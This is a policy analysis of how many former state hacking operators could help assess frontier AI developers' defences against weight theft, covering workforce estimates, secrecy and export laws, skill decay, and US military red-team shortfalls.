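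That forecast now looks at least partly right for the profession as a whole. According to the *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), a review for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, American colleges awarded about 25,000 degrees and certificates in the most relevant field in 2022, up 271 percent in ten years.

Higher pay does less to relieve a shortage of intrusion tradecraft. It can persuade a student to take a course, but few employers outside government and its contractors can offer years of practice inside foreign networks. A company that wants an experienced operator mostly has to hire one away from the state, which leaves the total unchanged. The NSA was still asking former staff to return in 2026, twelve years after the forecast. High private salaries do help assessors, though, because they draw experienced people out of classified work.

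### The size of an operation and the size of the pool

Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had spent five years at the NSA, approached the question as an employer would, by imagining that North Korea had ordered him to build a force to attack the United States. His talk *Kim Jong-il and me* (Miller, 2010) set out the force's tasks, layout and timetable. He gave it first at NATO's cyber defence centre and then to hackers at DEF CON in Las Vegas. According to the DEF CON notice (*Kim Jong-il and Me*, 2010), he drew on his experience of testing companies' defences and finding flaws.

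Engadget's *Charlie Miller and Kim Jong-Il could pwn the Internet* (2010) says Miller would need "a thousand or so hackers", ranging from an elite to people with basic college training, as well as two years and $100 million. St. Louis Magazine's *A Hacker’s Life* puts the cost at $49 million. The two sums would roughly agree if the smaller one covered a single year.

Miller's plan was for a broad campaign against power grids, telephone networks and millions of computers. Much of that work is routine, so he could staff it partly with recent graduates. The plan is useful evidence that even an ambitious force needs only a limited number of exceptional people, but it can't show how many exist. An attack on one AI developer would also need a different mix of staff, with fewer people controlling large numbers of ordinary computers and more studying the company.

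The 1,000 people in RAND's definition of OC5 are the staff of one operation. The number of people worldwide with top-tier skill could be much larger. If a top nation ran three of its few yearly OC5 operations at the same time without sharing staff, it would need 3,000 people, and more than one country can run OC5 operations.

The pool of people useful to an assessor could also be smaller than 1,000, because compartmentation lets few of an operation's staff see all of it. A country could staff an OC5 operation but have only a few dozen people who could describe the whole operation from experience.

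An informal calculation from 2023 measured labour instead of people. Its purpose was to work out how long AI systems would need to carry out a state-grade attack. It started from the technology executives' guess that 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds attack, reduced this to 200 because victims have reason to exaggerate, and assumed that each worked eight full weeks:

200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

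The estimate also included at least 10,000 hours for building a worldwide network of servers, a figure based on intuition. The overall estimate for an attack on a very valuable target was at least 10,000 hours. A reader objected that even this was probably too high, and the person who made the estimate agreed that an outstanding team might need only hundreds or thousands of hours, while a poor one might need hundreds of thousands.

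At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 hours is a year's work for five people. A thousand people working on an OC5 operation for a year would put in about 200 times as much. The two figures are compatible because the first is a rough minimum for a serious attack and the second describes the most demanding operations that states attempt. Neither figure gives the number of experts, because the same people can work on one attack after another. Ten attacks in a year might involve 50 people, or the same five working faster.

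The number 1,000 appears in Gosler's estimate, Miller's plan, RAND's definition and the Microsoft president's guess about SolarWinds. These sources don't really agree, because Gosler was estimating how many Americans had certain skills, while the others were describing the staff of a force or an operation. The match may also reflect people's tendency to choose round numbers when they lack exact data.

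### From "50 to 1" to 175,000

RAND's 2024 study says that Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, "implied" that China had more than 175,000 hackers. It cites his opening statement to a House subcommittee on 27 April 2023 but shows no calculation for the figure.

Wray said that Chinese hackers outnumbered the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, but he gave no total that day. Warminsky reports in *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’* that Wray was asking for 192 more cyber positions at the time.

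To get 175,000 from that ratio, the FBI would need 3,500 cyber personnel, but it has reported far fewer. In his January 2024 *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, Wray (2024) repeated the ratio and said that the FBI had "over 1,000 cyber personnel", which would mean at least 50,000 Chinese hackers. The head of the FBI's cyber division had earlier told Congress of "more than 800 cyber-trained agents", according to The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes US More Vulnerable on Cyber*. That count would give about 40,000 hackers, but it leaves out the FBI's analysts.

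RAND may have counted intelligence analysts who do not work on cyber cases. Wray (2023) listed 3,215 intelligence analysts across all the FBI's work in written testimony on the same budget, and adding a few hundred cyber agents would bring the total to 3,500. However, his ratio compared Chinese hackers with "FBI Cyber personnel", which fits the narrower count better.

His words therefore support a minimum of about 50,000. Because he said "at least", the total could be 175,000, but his words don't imply that. The total also depends on who counts as a hacker. China has a cyber militia of civilian reservists who already have offensive skills. According to Margin Research's *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (2025), the gap between these reserves and full-time forces is far narrower than in other kinds of warfare, and some units can move quickly from support to front-line work. Including them could change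 the total a great deal, but it would reveal little about how many Chinese hackers could take part in an OC5 operation.

### General workforce counts

Official employment statistics offer larger samples and clearer methods, but they measure a different population. NCSES put the American cybersecurity workforce at between 164,000 and 3,492,000 people. The low figure covers one occupation in the federal classification, and the high one covers nine whose members may do security work as all or part of their job. Two commercial counts from 2023 fall between them, at 1.18 million and 1.34 million.

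These totals mix people who check that a company follows its password rules with people who take apart malicious software, and none of the totals separates out experience of state intrusions. Counting the top 1 percent of the workforce as elite would give about 1,600 or about 35,000 people, depending on which occupations are included, but there is no evidence that any of them has ever worked against a foreign network. Formal education isn't a reliable way to identify the experts either, because only 46 percent of the college graduates in these nine occupations had a degree closely related to their work.

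Figures for unfilled jobs cause the same confusion. In *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, Schneier was sceptical of a widely repeated claim that the world had 3.5 million cybersecurity vacancies. He quoted the security writer Ben Rothke, who argued that there was no shortage of generalists or middle managers. A country can have many such people but very few who have run a long intrusion, or the reverse, so an assessor can learn little from a surplus or shortage in the wider profession.

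### A worked estimate

An assessor can learn more by starting with one suitable unit and estimating how many of its former staff would be independent and reasonably up to date. The example below begins with the 2,000 people reported to have worked in the NSA's Tailored Access Operations (TAO) before its reorganisation. **Every share after that first figure is an assumption, chosen to show the method.**

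In the example, hands-on staff are those who find flaws, write exploits, build implants or operate inside target networks. The calculation assumes that the unit replaces those who leave. It counts departures over five years, because skill and knowledge of current methods fade. Relevant work means a job that keeps the skill in use, such as testing defences or investigating state intrusions. The last step removes anyone with a tie to an AI developer or one of its suppliers, because they might have an interest in an assessment's result.

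| Step | Low shares | Middle shares | High shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the unit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hands-on staff | 20%, or 400 | 40%, or 800 | 60%, or 1,200 |
| Hands-on staff who leave each year | 5%, or 20 | 8%, or 64 | 12%, or 144 |
| Departures in five years | 100 | 320 | 720 |
| Those still in relevant work | 40%, or 40 | 60%, or 192 | 80%, or 576 |
| Those with no tie to an AI developer or its suppliers | 30%, or 12 | 50%, or 96 | 70%, or about 400 |

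The middle value for each share gives an estimate of 96 people. The high estimate is more than 30 times the low one because the four shares are multiplied together, even though none of them varies by more than a factor of three. Either extreme would require all four shares to be at the same end of their ranges. If each share could fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, about nine in ten results would be between roughly 40 and 200.

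However, the shares are probably not independent, because AI developers and their suppliers want to hire people who have kept their skills current. If many former staff stay in relevant work, more of them are likely to have ties to these companies, which makes the result of 400 especially unlikely.

Even if there were 96 such people, not all of them would be available as advisers. Some would refuse or be too busy, and legal limits would restrict what all of them could use and say. They would also have different specialities. If they were divided evenly between exploits, implants and operations, there would be about 30 in each group. Some of those would have left the unit after only a year or two, and many would never have worked on one of its highest-priority operations.

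### Which shares matter most

Changing one share at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where better information would help:

| Share | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who do hands-on work | 20% to 60% | 48 to 144 |
| Hands-on staff who leave each year | 5% to 12% | 60 to 144 |
| Former staff with no tie | 30% to 70% | 58 to 134 |
| Former staff still in relevant work | 40% to 80% | 64 to 128 |

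The share of staff who do hands-on work has the widest effect on the estimate. The unit's personnel records would show what it is, and the NSA could publish a rounded percentage without revealing the headcount or any names. The Pentagon now tracks its military cyber staff by work role, so it could publish the same figure for Cyber Command. An auditor with access to secret records could also check the numbers and release only the percentages.

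The rate of departure may be even more uncertain than the table suggests. If the "low dozens" who left TAO during the 2025 cuts were 30 people, or 1.5 percent of the staff, applying that rate to the hands-on staff would reduce the final result from 96 to 18. That may be too low, because the figure may cover only departures caused by the cuts, and TAO normally had high turnover. Annual departure figures, broken down by role and length of service, would show which rate is more accurate.

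Assessors have some choice in what counts as a tie. Google develops AI models and owns Mandiant, so a strict rule would exclude every Mandiant investigator, even those with little or no involvement in AI. It would also exclude the security teams at Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing power to AI developers. An assessor might instead exclude only people with a tie to the developer being examined. If 90 percent passed that looser test, the middle result would rise from 96 to about 173. Developers and their main suppliers could make this share easier to estimate by disclosing how many former state operators they employ.

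An anonymous survey of former staff could show what share still do relevant work. It would need to reach people outside reunions and professional networks, because those who have moved to unrelated jobs are the least likely to appear there. This share has the smallest effect of the four, so it is the lowest priority.

### Former staff of other services

The example's figure could be much too low because it covers only one American unit. People can learn similar skills in US Cyber Command's teams and in the British, Israeli and other services, and many former members of these teams and services now work in private security.

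Under some further assumptions, adding units aligned with Cyber Command and Israel's Unit 8200 to the 96 from TAO would bring the total to about 420 independent former staff. If a tenth of the 14,542 people in the Cyber Command units do hands-on work, the other middle shares from the example would add about 175. For Unit 8200, the assumptions are that a tenth of its reported 5,000 people do such work and that a fifth of those leave each year, because many are conscripts. With the last two shares unchanged, Israel would add 150. The total excludes Britain, Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands, and contractors who worked beside government operators would increase it further.

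This argument is convincing about the world's supply of expertise. Several states have trained people for decades, and China's forces are growing and improving. Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) describes how the Chinese military's cyber operations became markedly more disciplined and technically sophisticated over ten years. Probably at least thousands of people worldwide, including those still serving, have hands-on experience in a capable state service.

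The argument is weaker when the aim is to find an assessor. Chinese or Russian veterans add to the number of possible attackers, but an American developer would be reckless to show them its defences, and their governments would hardly let them help. The services of friendly countries also vary in skill. Someone who left Unit 8200 or an American military team after three years may have done excellent work on one narrow task but never faced a well-prepared defender. Adding such people to former TAO staff enlarges the pool but lowers its average experience.

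Nationality can also limit whom an assessor can recruit. Anyone who sees secret government information normally needs a clearance from that government, so an American assessor whose work involves such information may have to leave out most of the Israelis and many of the British. If the work uses only the developer's own information, the assessor can recruit more widely, and on the assumptions above, several hundred people from friendly services might qualify. However, the assessor would have to judge the experience of former staff whose agencies will not discuss what they did.

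## What a former operator can use and say outside government

An operator who leaves an agency to work for an assessor loses the agency's tools, its access to foreign networks, and most of their colleagues. They still know a good deal about how states break into computer systems, but the law prevents them from telling an AI developer much of it. Some of what they remember will be out of date.

### Secrecy agreements and review before publication

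Americans sign nondisclosure agreements before they get access to secret intelligence. *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, describes two standard forms that bind signers for life. People who sign Form 312 promise not to give classified information to anyone without verifying that the recipient may have it. Form 4414 covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods, has its own access controls, and includes much of a hacking unit's work. Signers must submit any writing that describes activities connected with SCI, even a novel, for review by the agency that gave them access.

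Form 4414 also applies to a document that its author plans to show privately to someone without SCI access, so a confidential report to an AI developer needs the same care as a published article.

Five former employees of defence and intelligence agencies brought the case. They argued that review before publication violated their right to free speech because the rules covered too much, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. The court ruled against them in June 2021, relying on *Snepp v. United States*, a 1980 decision in which the Supreme Court let the CIA enforce a prepublication review agreement against a former officer. In May 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

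The employees had also objected that reviewers could remove information that was already public. The Fourth Circuit replied that anyone may guess at a secret, but that when a former official repeats the guess, people will take it as confirmation. So an incident responder who has studied the leaked NSA tools can discuss them openly, while someone who used them at work may not be free to say whether they are genuine.

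Former NSA staff may publish information that is unclassified and approved for release, and must submit a text for review if they are unsure whether it qualifies. The agency aims to finish a review in 25 days. The Defense Department asks for articles at least ten working days before publication. These targets aren't binding, and an agency can refer a text to other agencies for review. One former CIA employee waited eleven months for a decision on a book. Another writer appealed and was able to publish about 80 percent of what the reviewers had first removed. A short technical report should take less time to review than a book, but even 25 days is long for a developer that wants the findings before it releases a model.

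### Foreign clients and export rules

American law also limits whom former intelligence staff may work for. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, people who held certain sensitive posts may not work for any foreign government on national security, intelligence, military matters or internal security for 30 months after leaving. The ban on working for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria is permanent.

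The head of each agency decides which posts count. *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells agency heads to consider whether the job requires a top-secret clearance with SCI access, and how long the access lasts. Many posts in the NSA's Tailored Access Operations (TAO) would probably qualify. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §989* summarises a similar law for former members of the armed forces who want to work for "countries of concern".

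These bans do not normally prevent a former operator from advising a private American developer. But they cover advice as well as employment, and they extend to work for companies that a foreign government controls or mainly finances. Someone who left a designated post last year might therefore need a waiver to help the UK AI Security Institute test a developer's defences, or to advise a developer that depends on a foreign state's investment fund.

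The head of the former employee's agency can waive the ban for up to five years after finding that the waiver won't harm national security. ODNI's directive set a stricter test, but Congress relaxed the law in December 2024. A person who knowingly breaks the ban, or fails to report work the law covers, can go to prison for up to five years.

Export rules can restrict technical information even when it isn't secret, and the Defense Department's reviewers also look for such information. Sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Frontier AI developers employ many foreign engineers, so a former operator may have to ask who will attend a briefing. The Commerce Department exempts much of the information ordinarily exchanged to report flaws and respond to incidents. Export rules are therefore a smaller obstacle to defensive work than secrecy agreements, but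 they matter a great deal to anyone who trains foreigners in offensive hacking or supplies them with tools for it.

### What TAO treated as secret

The NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010), which the American Civil Liberties Union has published, shows how TAO's rules separated general facts from secret details. It covers about forty kinds of information. Computer network exploitation is the agency's term for breaking into computers to gather intelligence. The US government classifies information as "Secret" if its release could seriously damage national security, and "Top Secret" if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

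| Subject | Unclassified in 2010 | Secret or Top Secret in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | TAO breaks into computers for foreign intelligence and to support American cyber attacks | The country or organisation it targets |
| Tools | TAO has tools, and they have cover names | What a tool does and how it hides |
| Software flaws | Technical details of a publicly known flaw that TAO exploits | Technical details of a flaw that is not publicly known |
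| Operations | TAO collects data from computers and networks | The target's network, the flaw used there and the location of an implant |
| Physical access | Nothing | The fact that TAO tampers with hardware or supply chains |

The guide lists the details of publicly known flaws as unclassified but marks them "for official use only", so a former employee would still have needed approval to release them as NSA information.

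It could also be hard to tell what was classified. The fact that TAO carried out computer network exploitation was unclassified, but the fact that it carried out "remote subversion" was Secret, even though the guide's glossary treats the two terms as near synonyms. A careful former employee would have good reason to ask for a review rather than rely on their own judgement.

Most of the secret entries stay classified for 25 years, so details recorded in 2016 would remain secret until 2041. The guide is 16 years old and the NSA may have changed it, but its basic distinction between general facts and operational details probably still applies. Physical access is especially hard to assess, because former staff may be free to say the least about it and incident responders also have little evidence of it.

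### A weakness with a secret explanation

Suppose a developer keeps its model weights on an isolated network, and everything that leaves the network passes through a commercial gateway that blocks large transfers. Suppose also that an assessor who used to work for TAO thinks a state could get past the gateway, because years ago the unit used a flaw in the same product line that nobody has made public. The 2010 guide shows how the rules would apply.

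The technical details of the flaw would be Top Secret, and so would the fact that TAO had used it against a particular target. The assessor couldn't tell the developer, the gateway's maker or colleagues without the right clearance. Even writing that their former work had taught them to distrust this gateway could be an unlawful disclosure, because it would point to an American capability.

| What the assessor might write | May it go in the report? | What can the reader check? |
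|---|---|---|
| The gateway contains this particular flaw | No, while the flaw is secret | The reader could test it, but can't be told |
| The gateway will fail, for a reason the assessor can't give | Probably not without the agency's approval | Only the assessor's reputation |
| The tests did not establish that the gateway would stop a top-tier state | Yes, if the tests support it | The records of the tests |
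| Any single gateway may fail, so the developer should add a different kind of barrier behind it | Yes, if public evidence supports it | The evidence, and whether the second barrier works |

The recommendation for a second barrier is the most useful, and public evidence alone can support it. The BRICKSTORM attackers, for example, hid their implant on firewalls and similar devices. The assessor should apply the same reasoning to every product at the edge of the network, because singling out one gateway might reveal the secret.

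A second barrier could also waste money, because the maker may have fixed the flaw by accident in an update years ago. The assessor no longer has the access needed to find out, and the reader can't check because they don't know the advice is based on a particular flaw.

Another member of the team could examine the gateway independently, perhaps with an AI model that searches for flaws. This is lawful only if the former operator doesn't steer the search. The simplest way to ensure that is for colleagues to test every product at the network's edge under a plan they drew up without the former operator's help. If they found the flaw, they could report it to the maker. Once the maker announced it, the assessment could cite the announcement and discuss the flaw's technical details, though the former operator still couldn't say that TAO had used it.

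The assessor could also take the concern back to the NSA. The agency might warn the maker or brief people at the developer who hold clearances. But if the NSA still uses the flaw, it has a reason to do neither, and the assessor may never learn what it decided.

An assessor would do the most harm by approving the gateway because they felt unable to explain their doubts. They can reduce this risk by stating the evidence for every control and saying where there is none. The developer would then know that nobody had shown the gateway to be safe, even without knowing why one member of the team distrusted it.

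### Knowledge held by a team

Even without these laws, a former operator could not reproduce an agency's work alone. The best-known study of this problem, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the world would lose some of its ability to make the weapons, and anyone who wanted to build them again would have to reinvent that part, even with the documents.

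The two researchers illustrated the point in an article for The Independent with the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists first thought the hard part was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

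There is also evidence that outsiders can accomplish a lot with explicit knowledge, the kind that can be written down. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. But the physicists never had to build the weapon, which would have required much of the tacit knowledge.

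Hacking is easier to relearn than bomb-making in one respect, because people can test an exploit at once. Staying hidden is harder to practise. An intelligence agency may sometimes learn from other sources, such as the victim's own messages, whether a defender noticed its operators, and the operators can then adjust their methods. Private testers rarely get such feedback against foreign defenders, so having had it is probably one of the most valuable parts of a former operator's experience.

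A team's knowledge is also built into its tools, and compartmentation may have kept an operator from learning how those tools work. Outside the agency, the operator has to find substitutes or rely on someone else to build them.

Taking the original tools is a serious crime. Peter Williams sold his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker and was sentenced to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He must also forfeit a house, watches and jewellery, according to News' *US sentences Australian man to 87 months in prison* (2026). The US Attorney said the components would have let Russia into millions of devices.

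### Ageing skills and unfamiliar targets

Some kinds of a former operator's knowledge go out of date faster than others. In *Toss If Perishable*, Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) distinguish "perishable" skills from "non-perishable" ones. Staff they consulted at a commercial security operations centre, where analysts watch companies' networks for intrusions, said that knowledge of a particular tool fades after an analyst stops using it. But the ability to choose the next piece of evidence and connect it with others lasts, and analysts take it from job to job.

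The team then tested whether it could teach the lasting skills directly. It staged attacks on a network of 15 virtual machines and prepared the data in advance so that students didn't need special tools. In the first exercise, students had to request each piece of evidence and explain why they wanted it. Twenty-five students took part in five sessions, which the researchers observed for 20 hours in total. Hahn and colleagues concluded that such exercises can focus on reasoning, and that students enjoyed them and thought they would help their careers.

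The study's distinction comes from what practitioners said, not from measurements of how fast skills fade, and its subjects were students learning defence, not former operators. It would still seem to apply to intrusion. Someone who left an agency in 2016 may still be good at deciding which administrator's account to target, but has to learn how today's cloud services record logins. A job testing or investigating current networks would keep much of this knowledge current.

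Few former operators have ever worked against an AI developer's training cluster. A cluster links thousands of specialised processors to shared storage, and software divides the work among the processors. An attacker needs to know where copies of the weights appear during training, which accounts can read them, and what an ordinary transfer looks like. Someone who knows office networks well may overlook a route that the developer's engineers would find obvious.

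Research on Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, suggests how much this kind of knowledge can matter. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compared the operation's costs and value for both sides and concluded that the balance between attack and defence can be judged only for particular organisational skills and technologies. Her brief for Harvard's Belfer Center points out that engineers pass on much of what they know about industrial control systems in person and never write it down, so attackers who want it may need human spies.

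A reviewer for the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and a weak basis for conclusions about attacks in general, but thought the article's most important point was its attention to the talent and skill of the people involved. Comparing Stuxnet with theft from a training cluster also calls for caution because much of the software on a cluster is ordinary and well documented, and a thief doesn't need to control centrifuges.

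Unfamiliarity with a developer's systems is also a smaller problem for an assessor than for an attacker, because the developer can give the assessor diagrams, accounts and time with its engineers. A former operator who has never seen a cluster could learn its general layout in a few weeks, and then consider how an attacker would learn the same things without the developer's help.

Judging a defence is also a different job from breaking in. An operator needs only one route that works, while an assessor has to consider every route, decide how likely each is to work and explain the answer to people who can't repeat every test. An operator's past successes are weak evidence about networks that were too difficult, particularly if a planner elsewhere had already removed those from the list of targets. Experience as a defender helps an assessor judge whether staff can run a proposed control every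 day without finding ways around it.

### Joyce's advice on stopping his own unit

A talk by Rob Joyce is good evidence that some of this knowledge can be both useful and public. In January 2016, while he still headed TAO, Joyce told a security conference in San Francisco how to make his unit's work harder (Joyce, 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*). *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) lists the six steps TAO followed once it had a target: reconnaissance, the initial break-in, securing a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting and extracting the data.

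He warned companies against relaxing their security even briefly, since a patient attacker will wait for such a moment. He recommended limiting access to people who need it, dividing networks into separate parts, and having an administrator who follows up on unusual activity. He said few things frustrated his unit more than being inside a network and knowing where the data were, but having no way to reach them.

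An assessor can use that remark directly. It suggests assuming that an attacker will get into an ordinary employee's computer, and putting considerable effort into the barriers between that computer and the weights. A former operator can also quote Joyce without deciding whether the general point is secret, because the head of the unit made it in public.

Security specialists already gave much the same advice, so Joyce's talk mainly confirmed which parts of it hinder a state attacker. He named no current tool or target. Ferran reports that he also claimed the NSA knew of very few zero-days, which nobody outside the agency could check. He spoke about large corporate networks in general. A developer that followed all his advice would be a harder target, but he said little about what TAO would try next.

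### Unit 8200's founders and Project Raven

Veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 have founded many successful security companies. Gil Shwed, a co-founder of Check Point, has said that the idea for its firewall came from his military service, and Nir Zuk, another veteran of the unit, founded Palo Alto Networks. These examples suggest that people can bring an understanding of security problems and a network of capable colleagues from secret work into business.

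The founders' success is weaker evidence about their intrusion skills. The unit chooses talented teenagers, some of whom would probably have done well anyway, and we hear less about veterans whose companies failed. Investors also value the unit's name. A firewall company needs engineers, salespeople and years of new development, so its success doesn't show that the founder could still break into a well-defended network.

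Project Raven shows that former operators can take their knowledge of planning and operations to a new employer. In January 2019 Reuters revealed that more than a dozen former American intelligence staff, including people from the NSA, had worked for this hacking operation in Abu Dhabi. It spied for the United Arab Emirates on foreign governments and militants, but also on journalists and human rights activists. Former members said that Americans researched targets and prepared attacks, while an Emirati usually gave the final command.

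But these people worked as a team with a government's money behind them, so they did not have to rely on one person's memory. They spied on iPhones with a system called Karma, which reportedly relied on exploits bought from outside suppliers. Many of the known targets were individuals' phones and accounts, and the public reports don't show that the team could have breached a company that had prepared for attacks by a top-tier state.

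The Americans also took legal risks that no assessor should take. In 2021 three former members of US intelligence or the military agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. The Justice Department had accused them of hacking crimes and of providing defence services to foreigners without the required export licence.

American officials treat expertise as something former staff keep after they leave and can take abroad. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, the official reason for the limits on foreign work is that foreign governments could gain the "experience and expertise" of former intelligence employees.

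### Which knowledge moves

Judgement is the part of a former operator's expertise that transfers best to work outside government. A former operator can usually still say which systems to study first, when a stolen password is preferable to an exploit, and when to wait. They can also keep the habit of looking for a way around a barrier instead of through it. These abilities stay with the person, and Joyce's talk shows that someone can discuss many of them without revealing an operation. However, they reflect one service's methods and the person's own role in its operations.

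Former operators mostly lose the use of their agency's current access, tools and specific flaws. The agency keeps the access and tools, and they are not allowed to reveal secret flaws they remember. They can write new exploits or tools after leaving, but that takes work and often a team. They keep their knowledge of particular products, which goes out of date unless they renew it by working on current systems.

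An assessor will therefore learn more by asking a former operator how they would plan a year-long attempt to steal the weights than by asking whether they know a way in. The operator can name the people and systems they would study first, the alarms they would worry about and the point at which they would try another route. Other specialists can then test each step on the developer's network, and the report can describe those tests without mentioning any earlier operation.

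## What happens when testers lack top-tier experience

For more than twenty years, the US military has had red teams attack its own networks during exercises, and the office that oversees these tests has published yearly reports on the results. These reports are the best public evidence of what happens when testers are supposed to imitate a top-tier state but can't work at that level.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons and other military equipment work under realistic conditions. In fiscal 2003, Congress told it to assess the security of military networks as well. DOT&E pays for the red teams' work in exercises, and analysts record what the defenders notice. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders see only a summary.

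### How the military's red teams qualify

The red teams belong mainly to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and the NSA certifies them. *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* (Edwards, 2024) describes the formal instruction in which the Pentagon set out their scope and authority in 2024. The teams need such rules partly because they attack networks the military is using.

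The military's testers divide attackers into four levels: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. Nascent and limited attackers have few skills and rely largely on tools that anyone can get. Moderate attackers can adapt malicious software to a target. Advanced attackers can run long operations that combine several sources of intelligence, so this level is the closest to RAND's OC4 and OC5.

In a typical exercise, a team has one or two weeks to break in, move through the network and find something useful. It may pass what it steals to the officers playing the enemy, who use it against the forces being trained. The teams prefer using stolen passwords to exploiting software flaws because defenders are less likely to notice. Real state operators often do the same, so even a moderately skilled team can imitate part of what they do.

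### Ten years of reports

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016 reported that demand for red teams had more than doubled in seven years and that more and more requests went unmet. At the start of that period, the military had "an enviable share" of master-level operators, but many had since left for private companies that offered higher pay and a more relaxed workplace. Congress had just required security assessments of all major weapons programmes, which would increase demand further.

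DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2018 recorded many further losses of master-level testers to jobs with better pay or less travel. Some assessments had to go ahead without a red team. One Army team took part in more than 200 events that year. It met its goals for imitating the enemy in most of them but increasingly needed extra time to succeed. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team's lack of time to prepare suitable attacks. It warned that testing against too weak an attacker could give commanders "a false sense of confidence".

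DOT&E repeated the warning a year later and described the gap between its red teams and state attackers as "widening". According to DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*, several teams imitated an enemy's methods well, but most worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely work at the level of an advanced state. DOT&E monitored more than 60 tests of 36 weapons and equipment programmes that year. Most of the tests used a much weaker attacker than the equipment would face in a war with such a state.

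Several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them. They were still certified, although DOT&E doubted they could stay certified. Certification shows that a team met a standard when it was last checked, but the people who met it may have left since then. DOT&E began lending these teams outside experts, hoping to make them usable again within a year.

In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared what US intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers with what the red teams could imitate. Its *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter lists the most frequent gaps: too little time on the network, limited tools, weaknesses in the teams' methods, unrealistic rules, and no plan for a complete campaign.

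DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reported the same gaps and called the overall gap "large". Private employers were now offering the best testers high salaries and remote work. The office admitted that it had only limited data on whether American forces could continue their missions under attack from an advanced adversary.

By fiscal 2023 the military had also lost many of its journeyman testers, the experienced people one grade below master. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for that year estimated that replacing them would take "many years" and much more money. This is worse than a shortage of masters alone, because a team's next masters normally come from its journeymen.

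DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 gave four reasons why tests were judged inadequate or only partly adequate. One was that some relevant threats, including cyber attacks, were missing. The summary did not report how often a lack of skilled testers was to blame.

In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E asks for more trained red teams and for expertise in cloud systems, radio links, unusual network protocols and AI. The chapter lists needs without measuring the gap, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2023.

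The office itself has also shrunk since the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut civilian staff in May 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the part that assesses cybersecurity went from ten authorised civilian posts to five in June 2025, then back up to nine by January 2026. These staff oversee the tests and are not on the red teams. Over the same fiscal year, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. GAO concluded that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth" of oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Future reports may therefore contain less evidence about the red teams, whatever condition the teams are in.

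### How much of the problem was skill

DOT&E never said how much each gap contributed to the overall weakness. The table sorts them by whether more experienced testers would close them.

| Gap | What DOT&E reported | Would more experienced testers close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the network | Most exercises lasted one or two weeks | Only partly, since the exercise sets the dates |
| Rules | Commanders seldom allowed attacks that would disrupt the exercise | No |
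| Tools | Teams lacked the time and money to develop new ones | Partly, if they also had time and money |
| Methods | Teams fell short of what intelligence agencies reported about advanced attackers | Largely |
| Planning a whole campaign | Teams had no coherent plan from beginning to end | Largely |
| Knowledge of the adversary | High classification kept some intelligence from assessment teams | Partly, if they had learned it in earlier jobs |

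The rules were a problem before the worst of the staff losses. In its assessments for fiscal 2015, DOT&E blamed the military's weaknesses partly on commanders' reluctance to include realistic cyber threats in training, Federal News Network reported. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered them to include such threats in 2011. Their reluctance is understandable, because a red team that shuts down a headquarters network on the first morning ruins the training for everyone else. But a master-level tester working under such rules can show little more than a moderate-level one.

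There is also good evidence that time matters. From about 2013, DOT&E let some red teams stay on military networks between exercises so they could explore slowly and avoid attention. By fiscal 2016, these longer operations had found serious weaknesses that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. Better testers and looser rules may also have helped the longer operations, but extra time is probably part of the explanation because the short exercises had missed these weaknesses for so long.

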